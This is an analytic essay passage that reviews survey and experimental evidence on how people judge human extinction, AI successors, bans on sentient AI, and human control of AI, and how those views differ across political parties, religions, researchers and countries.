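Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, investigated which of these views people hold. They first asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad. While 78% said it would, about one in five chose "not bad". People who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). On average, participants said that reducing the risk of extinction deserved more government money than areas like education and health care. They probably wouldn't vote that way, since few voters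 rank AI among their top issues.

### Parfit's comparison

For their main experiments, Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people agree that peace is best and the death of everyone is worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and 99% dying, or between 99% and 100% dying. He expected most people to choose the first, but he chose the second. The researchers replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered 99% to 80% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

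A catastrophe that killed 80% of the 8 billion people alive would kill 6.4 billion, and killing everyone else would add 1.6 billion deaths. If only these deaths count, the first difference is four times as large as the second. Parfit's answer depends on counting future people as well. Bostrom has estimated that humanity could still have at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, a figure he considers conservative. If extinction prevents all of them, the second difference is more than a million times as large as the first.

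This calculation assumes that it is a loss if happy people never come into existence, which many people doubt. The 183 Americans were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who rejects the assumption can choose the first difference without overlooking anything. But Parfit's answer doesn't strictly require the assumption, since Cohen's followers could say that the end of humanity destroys something irreplaceable, however many people would have lived later.

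### What changes people's answers

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the comparison. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the 100% catastrophe last then said which difference was greater. The table shows the share of them who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning that they chose the second difference:

| Version | UK | US |
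|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| As in the first version, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a very long and happy future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

The UK sample had 1,251 people and the US sample had 855. Every increase over the first version was statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the US, which narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.059). It is therefore uncertain whether the sterilization version had any effect in the US.

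Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras and so pay more attention to the species. So does the British sterilization result, because nobody dies in that version. The reminder is weaker evidence because it gave participants the main argument for Parfit's answer, that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after the larger one. Some participants may simply have followed that suggestion. After reading the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit.

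In the happy-future version, humanity was certain to recover and have a very long future with no more war, crime or sadness, while extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Any of these changes could have contributed to the 77%, and few people believe that such a future is guaranteed.

The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently, who were 17% of British respondents in the first version and 22% of those who read the reminder. This could distort the comparison, because the version people read may have affected whether they were left out. But the pattern remains if we count everyone who read each version. Among British respondents, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the first version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the happy future.

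The exclusions matter more for a study of unusual verdicts, because they kept the people with the most unusual views on extinction from reaching the main question. Someone who thinks the Earth would be better off without humans, or that it would be kinder for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in the ruins, would probably not rank extinction last. Among 99 University of Oxford students who read the first version, 34 did not give the expected ranking.

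### People who work to prevent extinction

Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The team found them through groups devoted to the subject and through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the first version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. In the version with the happy future, 35 of 37 (95%) did.

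In the first version, the share was 62 points higher among these people than among the British public, a much larger gap than any between the religious groups in Pew's surveys. When both groups read that humanity would have a wonderful future, the gap fell to 18 points. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how people imagine the future, and less from how much they would value a good one. The fall may exaggerate this somewhat, because a group that starts at 86% cannot rise by more than 14 points.

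The sample is also small, and only 14% were women. People probably choose to work on existential risk because they already think extinction would be uniquely bad, so the result doesn't show that the work changes their views. The Oxford students were much closer to the general public, at 37% in the first version and 77% with the happy future.

### If AI successors inherit the world

In every version of Schubert and colleagues' experiment, nobody remains after extinction. They did not test a version in which AI successors replace humanity, so the results don't show how participants would have judged one.

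Suppose humans gradually stop having children, and conscious AI systems then enjoy the long and happy future that the experiment described for humanity. People who care mainly about violent or early deaths would object to little in this outcome. People who care about how much happiness the future contains might think the AIs make up for most of the loss, as successionists do. But people who want humanity itself to continue would find this world about as bad as an empty one. Both of the last two groups could have judged extinction uniquely bad in the happy-future version, so the 77% may include people who would disagree completely about AI successors.

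The sterilization version comes closest to a peaceful end of humanity. Unlike in Tegmark's Descendants scenario, however, a catastrophe makes people sterile against their will, and no worthy non-human descendants replace them. The description of the happy future would also need to change, because AI successors could preserve human knowledge and culture even if no humans were left.

A better experiment would tell everyone that humans die out peacefully, then randomly vary whether they are followed by nobody, unconscious machines, or conscious AIs with wonderful lives. If conscious successors made people much less likely to call the outcome uniquely bad, this would suggest that many care more about good lives than about the human species. To find out whether communities differ, researchers would also have to compare the size of this effect among, say, regular churchgoers and atheists, or Republicans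 and Democrats. Schubert and colleagues compare countries, students and people devoted to preventing extinction, but not religious or political groups. The implant and uploading studies can't fill this serious gap, because a person may object to a chip in their own brain for reasons unrelated to who should succeed humanity.

### How many people would ban such AI?

Pollsters have more often asked whether anyone should build AI that could replace humanity. The Sentience Institute put such questions to US adults in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports responses from 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, and another 1,099 who answered a supplementary questionnaire that summer. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI.

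Opposition to building digital minds had grown since 2021. In that time, a Google engineer had publicly argued that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The survey cannot show whether either event changed people's minds, but a ban plausibly seems more urgent when the technology seems closer.

Some supporters of a ban on sentient AI may fear that it would take over, and others that companies would make it suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban partly to prevent machines from suffering. In 2023, 38% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 7% wanted to ban sentient AI and also to give it rights if it existed. Someone who holds both views may doubt that sentient AIs would be happy, but may not think it would be a catastrophe if happy ones replaced humanity.

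A year later, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found much less support for a ban. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults from Prolific about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban developing and deploying such systems, and 41% disagreed.

Sentience and subjective experience are very similar ideas, so the difference between 69% and 31% is surprising. Even if everyone who was neutral or unsure in the 2024 survey had supported a ban, the total would have been only 59%. The word "sentient" may remind people of hostile robots in films. Dreksler and colleagues also asked about milder measures, such as regulation and safeguards, so people who wanted caution had other ways to express it. The samples also came from different places. It would be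 unwise to cite either figure alone as the American public's view of digital minds.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers have more influence than any other profession over whether such systems exist. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The survey predates most of the recent progress in AI, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. It also included no sample of the public for comparison.

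Dreksler and colleagues made that comparison. Besides the 825 members of the public, they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. The two groups answered the same questions about AI systems with subjective experience:

| Statement | Researchers: agree / disagree | Public: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban them | 15% / 66% | 31% / 41% |
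| Developers should actively try to build them | 41% / 33% | 27% / 46% |
| Society should protect their welfare for their own sake | 46% / 30% | 43% / 32% |
| They should have some civil and political rights | 29% / 49% | 36% / 48% |
| They should be free to act without others controlling them | 29% / 57% | 33% / 51% |

Researchers were clearly more in favour of creating such systems than the public, though fewer than half of them wanted developers to try. The two groups differed much less on how people should treat the systems once they exist.

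The last statement is the most relevant to replacement, because AIs could hardly become the leading form of intelligence while humans controlled them. Majorities of both groups rejected it. About three in ten people accepted it, but they are not necessarily successionists. They may have imagined a few free robots living among humans, as in Tegmark's Libertarian Utopia.

The disagreement about building these systems doesn't seem to come from different expectations about when they will arrive. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for the year by which such a system was 50% likely to exist, the median answer in both groups was 2050. The public gave a higher probability that such systems will never exist (a median of 25%, versus 10% among researchers), but that would give people little reason to support a ban.

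Beliefs about danger are a more plausible explanation. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public averaged 0.8 on the statement that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, while researchers averaged 0.3. But the public was also slightly more inclined than researchers to think that such AI could behave more morally towards humanity. Perhaps people imagine that an AI with feelings could be either kinder or crueller than one without them.

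Profession may not be the cause of these differences. About two-thirds of the researchers were 35 or younger, and few were women. In the public sample, women were generally more opposed than men to developing such systems. Dreksler and colleagues compared the two groups' averages without adjusting for age or gender, so part of the gap may reflect the age and gender of people who become AI researchers. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, which makes it less likely that people with strong opinions on subjective experience were especially eager to respond.

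### Safeguards against suffering

Dreksler and colleagues also ran a vignette experiment. Participants imagined that it was 2034 and that they worked at a technology company. They had come to believe that the company's largest AI model might have subjective experience. One version added that the company had no safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, another said that it did, and a third did not mention safeguards. These shares supported the project:

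| Version | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not mentioned | 54% | 42% |
| No safeguards | 22% | 21% |
| Safeguards in place | 56% | 48% |

Learning that there were no safeguards reduced support by 32 points among researchers and 21 points among the public. Both drops are larger than the 12-point gap between the groups when the story did not mention safeguards, and that gap almost disappeared when participants learned there were no safeguards. So the two groups seem to agree that it is wrong to risk making an AI system suffer. Some participants may also have taken the lack of safeguards as a sign that the company was careless in general, and worried about people as well as the AI.

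The public was considerably more tolerant here than when asked whether developers should actively try to build such systems, which only 27% supported. This may be because the model in the story already exists and only might have experiences, and respondents aren't told whether the company intended this. People might therefore find a future with digital minds more acceptable if it came about by accident, even though the resulting world would be the same. It is reasonable to judge the people who made that world by their intent, but it would be odd to judge the world itself that way.

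Specialists also disagree about digital minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimate was a 65% chance that someone will create a digital mind by 2100. Assuming the first arrives by 2040, they expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of that date. They disagreed about whether these minds' lives would be good or bad overall, leaning only slightly towards good.

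They were also divided on a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, again leaning slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare, while opponents worried that the first digital minds could then be created when the stakes are higher. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Even so, the people who take digital minds most seriously disagree about whether they want them soon, which undermines the idea that everyone would welcome digital minds if they understood them better.

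### Religion among researchers and the public

The supplement to the study by Dreksler and colleagues also contains some direct evidence about religion. Participants rated how religious they were on a seven-point scale. Among the public, more religious people were more likely to support a ban on AI systems with subjective experience and to want regulation now. But among AI researchers, more religious people were more likely to say that governments should encourage the development of such systems.

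If this reversal is real, it would be evidence against the idea that religious belief by itself makes people reject digital minds. One explanation is that religious people who think it wrong to create minds rarely become AI researchers, so the religious researchers who remain are unusually comfortable with the technology. Another is that religiosity partly reflects where researchers live. The public sample was entirely American, while more than half of the researchers lived outside North America. Dreksler and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, political orientation and use of AI, but not for country. If researchers from more religious countries are also more optimistic about AI, religion would seem to increase support even if it had no effect.

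The reversal could also be a coincidence. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. It covered 14 statements about governance, risks and benefits in two samples, so one or two of the 28 results for religiosity could easily be significant by chance. The result for the public is easier to believe because it fits the religious gap in Pew's surveys on brain implants, but the result for AI researchers needs confirmation.

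Researchers who were more religious were also slightly less likely to say that AI systems with subjective experience should receive the same respect and treatment as people. This is consistent with their support for AI development, since someone who thinks that only humans bear God's image may see little danger in building a very sophisticated machine. They might be much less enthusiastic about a machine meant to replace humanity, but the survey didn't ask about that.

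## Automation and AI control: political groups in the United States

American pollsters compare views on AI by political party far more often than by religion or profession. They mostly ask about jobs, regulation and control over AI, and seldom about a whole future, such as what the world might be like in 2200.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults. In the survey, 52% felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. Most respondents (71%, up from 64% in 2024) expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expected more.

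McClain and Park split these answers by age but not by party. The closest party figures on the concern question are from a year earlier, in June 2025, when Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Pew also reported that the figure for Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while the figure for Republicans had fallen by nine points since 2023, which puts their 2023 figure at about 59%.

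Since then Democrats seem to have become the more worried party, though the size of the gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. In a survey that month by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). When YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in May, the gap was only nine points (77% and 68%).

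### Jobs and trust

In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI's impact on employment would be positive or negative, which comes closer to asking for a judgment than asking whether people expect fewer jobs. Among Democrats, 66% expected a negative impact and 7% a positive one, compared with 50% and 16% of Republicans. Earlier in the year, Democrats were also more likely to worry about their own jobs or hours (35%, compared with 21% of Republicans). Among people who work, the figures are about 48% and 30%.

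These gaps could mean that Democrats expect more job losses, or that they mind the same losses more, and the survey doesn't show which. The parties differed less about AI in general than about jobs. In the survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's overall impact on the country to be negative, a difference small enough to be chance.

Some of the partisan difference probably has little to do with AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 and February 2026. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so the question was about different governments. Democrats also became more distrustful of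 companies relative to Republicans, but this shift was smaller. In 2024 the parties were one point apart on whether US companies would develop AI responsibly, and by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more distrustful.

Opposition to local data centres has risen in both parties, and the gap between them has not widened. Annenberg found that between early 2026 and the summer, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. On AI policy more generally, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agree with neither party.

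### Agreement on control

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents, including 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Most voters in both parties also supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans) and agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control (87% and 82%).

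The institute says the parties differ by two to six points on its main safety items, although the five pairs of figures it lists differ by one to five points. The sample included about 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans, so a five-point gap on such questions could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to show that the parties agree exactly, but it rules out a large split.

The AI Policy Institute has an interest in the result. In *New Polling* (2026), it describes its role as educating policymakers and the public about urgent needs in AI policy. The institute published its full questions, which favored agreement with the three control statements. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), voters could only agree, disagree or say they were not sure, and they read no argument against any of the three. One statement combined a claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these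 systems" with a call for Congress to act, so a voter who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to be careful had no good answer. Proposals that the institute presented with the views of both supporters and critics received 55% to 71% support, less than any of the control statements.

The sample is another reason for caution, because it came from online opt-in panels. Among these voters, concern about AI rose from 41% at ages 18 to 34 to 73% at 65 and over. Pew's probability sample from the same month shows hardly any rise, with 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those 65 and over more concerned than excited. Pew asked different questions, used different age bands, and surveyed all adults, not only likely voters. But opt-in samples are known to be least reliable for young adults, so the institute's age gap is doubtful.

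The evidence for agreement between the parties looks stronger, because it comes from an AP-NORC probability sample of 2,140 adults. Labow reports that about eight in ten thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. The parties also agreed about protecting workers and promoting innovation, but disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

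The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, found less support (64%) for a similar view in its October 2025 poll. Its questionnaire separated "never" from "not until it is safe", whereas someone who agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement could have meant either.

### What happens when the alternative changes

The AI Policy Institute tested whether support for oversight depends on how the question is worded. It asked voters eight questions about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of AI models to 78% for mandatory safety rules. The institute concludes that a majority favours oversight however the question is framed. This holds for all eight questions, but they differ in the policies they describe as well as in wording. Someone could consistently want companies to meet safety standards but not want the government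 to test their models.

A cleaner test keeps one policy the same and changes only what it competes with. The institute did this with two bans. The first would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, and the second would keep new data centres out of the voter's community. The table shows the share that chose the first option in each pair:

| First option | Alternative | All | Democrats | Republicans |
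|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | No regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Safety rules | 21% | 26% | 18% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57% | 63% | 49% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI rules | 38% | 44% | 29% |

When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI, but only 21% did when the alternative was safety rules. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure. The institute's interpretation, that voters mainly opposed leaving AI unregulated, is sensible. The gap between the parties also narrowed, with Democrats 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban over no regulation but only eight points more likely to choose it over safety rules.

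The pairs are slightly less balanced than the institute suggests when it says that its forced choices set each option against its strongest objection. The description of safety rules mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the description of no regulation doesn't mention faster innovation or any other benefit. This probably inflated the 78%, though a better description is very unlikely to have reversed a result of 78% to 8%.

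### Leadership and companies

The parties disagree more about US leadership in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats say it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. The age gap is larger, with 56% of people 65 and over saying this compared with 26% of those under 30. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (60% compared with 45%).

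Another 35% of Democrats call AI leadership somewhat important, so few are indifferent to it. The party gap nearly disappears when the alternative is different. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between two goals: keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, or giving developers the freedom to innovate. 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans chose the first. Democrats may therefore care less than Republicans about winning a race but still not want a rival to have the most powerful AI.

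Support for cooperating with other countries also depends on how the question is asked. In May, a Fox News (2026) poll asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act alone. In the AI Policy Institute's poll a month later, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. Republicans may object more to coordination in general than to a particular agreement on safety.

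Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of highly visible brands in America, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The newspaper overstates the case when it claims that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies, since 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

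Anthropic, new to the ranking, had a gap of only one point. Earlier in the year, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If people rate AI companies partly by their relations with the president, these scores are poor evidence of what the parties want from the technology.

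### Two results that don't fit the stereotypes

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, combining a national sample with larger samples from five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. They asked voters about statements by five public figures without naming the speakers.

The most popular statement was Leo XIV's, with 60% agreeing that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, was second, with 44% agreeing that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and serves to install a rich elite. The OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman got 38% for a statement about scientific progress, and David Sacks, then the White House official responsible for AI, got 35% for one about cutting red tape.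 The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came last, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing that AI is perhaps the best thing our civilisation has created and that developing it is "a moral obligation".

This shows that a critique of AI as a tool of the rich can win more agreement than praise for AI, even when the critic is a Republican. But the five statements address different questions. Leo's is easy to agree with, since even a transhumanist who wants to upload their mind could accept that developers should think about morality. Andreessen's makes several bold claims, and a voter who rejects one may reject the whole statement. Toscano and Stone report agreement only for voters as a whole, so their figures don't show whether Democrats or Republicans liked Hawley's statement more.

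The Institute for Family Studies, which sponsored the survey, has publicly opposed preemption, meaning federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as they could, and some respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI.

They also ran an experiment that randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position. Both Trump and Harris voters became more favourable to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans were divided on federal preemption of state AI laws. Those in strongly Republican states turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while those in Democratic states favoured them.

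The second result is nearly the opposite. The Christian Post's *Survey* describes a late-2025 poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. In the poll, 41% supported giving "an advanced AI system authority to control public policymaking decisions", as did 55% of conservatives. Of all respondents, 36% would let AI control individual rights, including those related to speech and religious practice, and 35% would give it authority over the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war.

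If the answers are taken literally, two in five young voters would accept something like Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator. Support among conservatives is especially surprising because they usually object to unelected authorities. If conservatives made up 30% of the sample, support among everyone else would have been about 35%. Heartland's researchers call the result an emerging "AI strong man mentality" and blame disillusionment with traditional institutions. This interpretation suits Heartland, which warns against concentrated power, and the reported figures don't test whether disillusionment is the cause.

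Other polls make the literal reading hard to accept. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. People who would not trust AI to decide a single loan would probably not trust it with all public policy. In a poll by the private firm Narrative Strategies, 79% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats were concerned about AI making decisions about people without enough human judgment.

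The Rutgers figures cover all adults, so young people could still be more willing than others to hand power to AI. But some supporters in the Heartland poll may have imagined an AI adviser that elected politicians could overrule. If the pollsters recruited online volunteers, bogus respondents may also have inflated Heartland's 41% figure. That figure needs to be confirmed by a poll that uses a probability sample and in which respondents are told whether anyone could overrule the AI or vote it out.

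### Why caution leaves the outcome open

Suppose the AI Policy Institute had asked Anna and Ben its question about AI smarter than humans. Anna could agree that companies must first show they can control it, because an AI that killed everyone would also end her hope of uploading her mind. Ben could agree because the condition would at least delay the world he fears. Both would be among the 82% who agreed, but once a company met the condition, Anna would want it to go ahead and Ben would look for another reason to stop it.

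An off switch would not settle their disagreement either. Nobody in 2200 was forced to upload or to leave decisions to AI, and every system could have an off switch that people don't want to use. Ben objects to what people chose to do with AI they could control. Even if Democrats and Republicans agree about control, we can't infer from that how many of them would share his objection.

The term "human control" also doesn't specify which humans have control. A Republican who wants America to act alone and a Democrat who wants an international agreement can both call human control a high priority. If one country used a perfectly obedient superintelligence to rule all the others, most of humanity would be disempowered even though humans controlled the AI.

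People who disagree about AI policy may still want the same future. Annenberg found that 57% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research. A Democrat who thinks AI is moving too fast and a Republican who thinks the pace is about right may both hope for a world in which AI cures cancer while people keep their jobs and run their own governments. They could disagree only about whether the present pace, or the present government, will lead to that world.

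## AI's place in society: differences between countries and cultures

Countries can differ far more over AI than American political parties do. In 2025, the shares of Republicans and Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life were one percentage point apart. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, this share ranged from about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece to 16% in South Korea. The median shares across the countries were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, and 42% equally concerned and excited.

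These feelings are about AI in daily life, which for most people means chatbots and phone apps. A South Korean who likes her translation app could still be as appalled as Ben by the world of 2200. Nearly all the international evidence has the same limitation.

### Richer countries are gloomier

In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026), and many said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety. When Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse, answers were on balance most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany, and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

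Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that the share of Americans polled who expected AI to make society better fell from 40% to 31% in a year, while the share who expected it to make society worse rose from 36% to 40%.

Wealth does not fully explain attitudes to AI, since Singapore is rich and its people remain positive. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling firm Ipsos, English-speaking countries stood out as more anxious. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts Britain in this group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. Products and services that use AI make 62% of Britons nervous and 29% excited, compared with averages of 50% and 51% across all the countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the average for nervousness a year earlier as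 52%, but Ipsos changes its list of countries, so the small drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

The same group can be both nervous and excited about AI. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) shows that people under 35 are the most likely to be nervous (52%) and the most likely to be excited (56%). A country can therefore look hopeful or fearful depending on which feeling a newspaper reports.

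Brazil shows how much poll results can depend on the question and the sample. It was among the most optimistic countries in Public First's poll and among the most worried in Pew's. Both results could be right, because a person can expect AI to improve society on balance and still be uneasy about it. But Pew tries to reach a cross-section of all adults, while online polls in poorer countries mostly reach younger, more educated people in cities. If Public First recruited its respondents online, some of the optimism it found in poorer countries may be specific to internet users.

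### A future with little work

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, has come closer to asking people to judge a future. For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, it asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to compare two societies in which AI handles most tasks. One guarantees everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions. The other guarantees everyone an income, and work is no longer central. Overall, 52% preferred the guaranteed jobs and 39% the guaranteed income. Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only narrowly in North America (47% to 41%).

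People who chose jobs mostly talked about identity, purpose and companionship. Their reasons resemble Ben's complaint about 2200, that people had lost something besides income. Only 27% of all participants said their current job was good by their own definition, so those who chose jobs were not simply defending the ones they have. But participants could not reject both societies, and humans are alive and provided for in both. Someone who chose the guaranteed income may want free time for her grandchildren, so her choice is not evidence that she would accept a world without future generations.

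More participants in the dialogue agreed (38%) than disagreed (28%) that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about AI's impact on people's lives. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven earlier rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. These figures are weak evidence of support for something close to Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator, because many people were comparing AI with governments they distrust. In the dialogue on AI wealth, 56% of participants distrusted their government. People also trusted chatbots (55%) more than the companies that make them (about 34%).

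The index's claim to have a representative sample of the globe is doubtful, at least if the earlier rounds resembled the one on AI wealth. Participants in that round came from Prolific, needed a reliable internet connection, and were mostly young (67% were under 35). Because 98% of them encountered AI at least weekly, people who avoid AI were nearly absent. The Collective Intelligence Project itself warns that this round is not a nationally representative poll.

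### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a large experiment on AI regulation in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants repeatedly chose between two proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal had three features that the researchers varied at random:

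- its aim, which was either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation
- who would write the rules, either governments or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international

Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This understates the preference a little, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the choices. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety roughly 61% of the time. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. Overall, people slightly preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones.

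The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and weaker still in China, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth driven by technology, but they did not test this. Support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the weaker preference for safety in China does not mean that people there oppose regulation.

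Chinese participants also preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries wanted international rules. This difference seems to reflect interests more than values, since people in the two countries that lead in AI have more to lose from sharing authority over it.

The experiment was about harms from AI at work, in policing and in war, so a person who put innovation first was not choosing to let AI replace humanity.

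### Income, growth, trust and jobs

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI more, even after adjustment for age and education. Without that adjustment, an effect of age, for example, could be mistaken for one of culture, because poorer countries have younger populations and young people often like new technology.

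Income itself is an unconvincing explanation, because richer people don't seem to be gloomier about AI. In the dialogue on AI wealth, 59% of financially comfortable participants expected AI's benefits to reach them, compared with 40% of those who were struggling. In the experiment on regulation, participants with high incomes, high education and professional jobs also put less weight on safety than others did.

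The prospect of economic growth is a more promising explanation. GZERO Media links developing countries' optimism to hopes that AI will expand their economies and people's opportunities. In the dialogue on AI wealth, 80% of participants from sub-Saharan Africa thought AI's benefits would probably reach their region, a higher share than in any other region. Recent growth cannot fully explain this optimism. Vietnam and India have grown fast, but average incomes in Nigeria, the most optimistic country in Public First's poll, have stagnated for a decade. Nigerians may be hopeful partly because they see more room for improvement.

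Exposure to job loss probably matters too. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. People also worry more in countries with more office work. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between people's occupations and their support for regulating AI. Perhaps people worry about their children's jobs or the whole economy as well as their own work. People can also fear for jobs and still be hopeful overall. In the 2025 dialogues, 55% expected AI to make good jobs scarcer, but 53% expected it to make their community better off.

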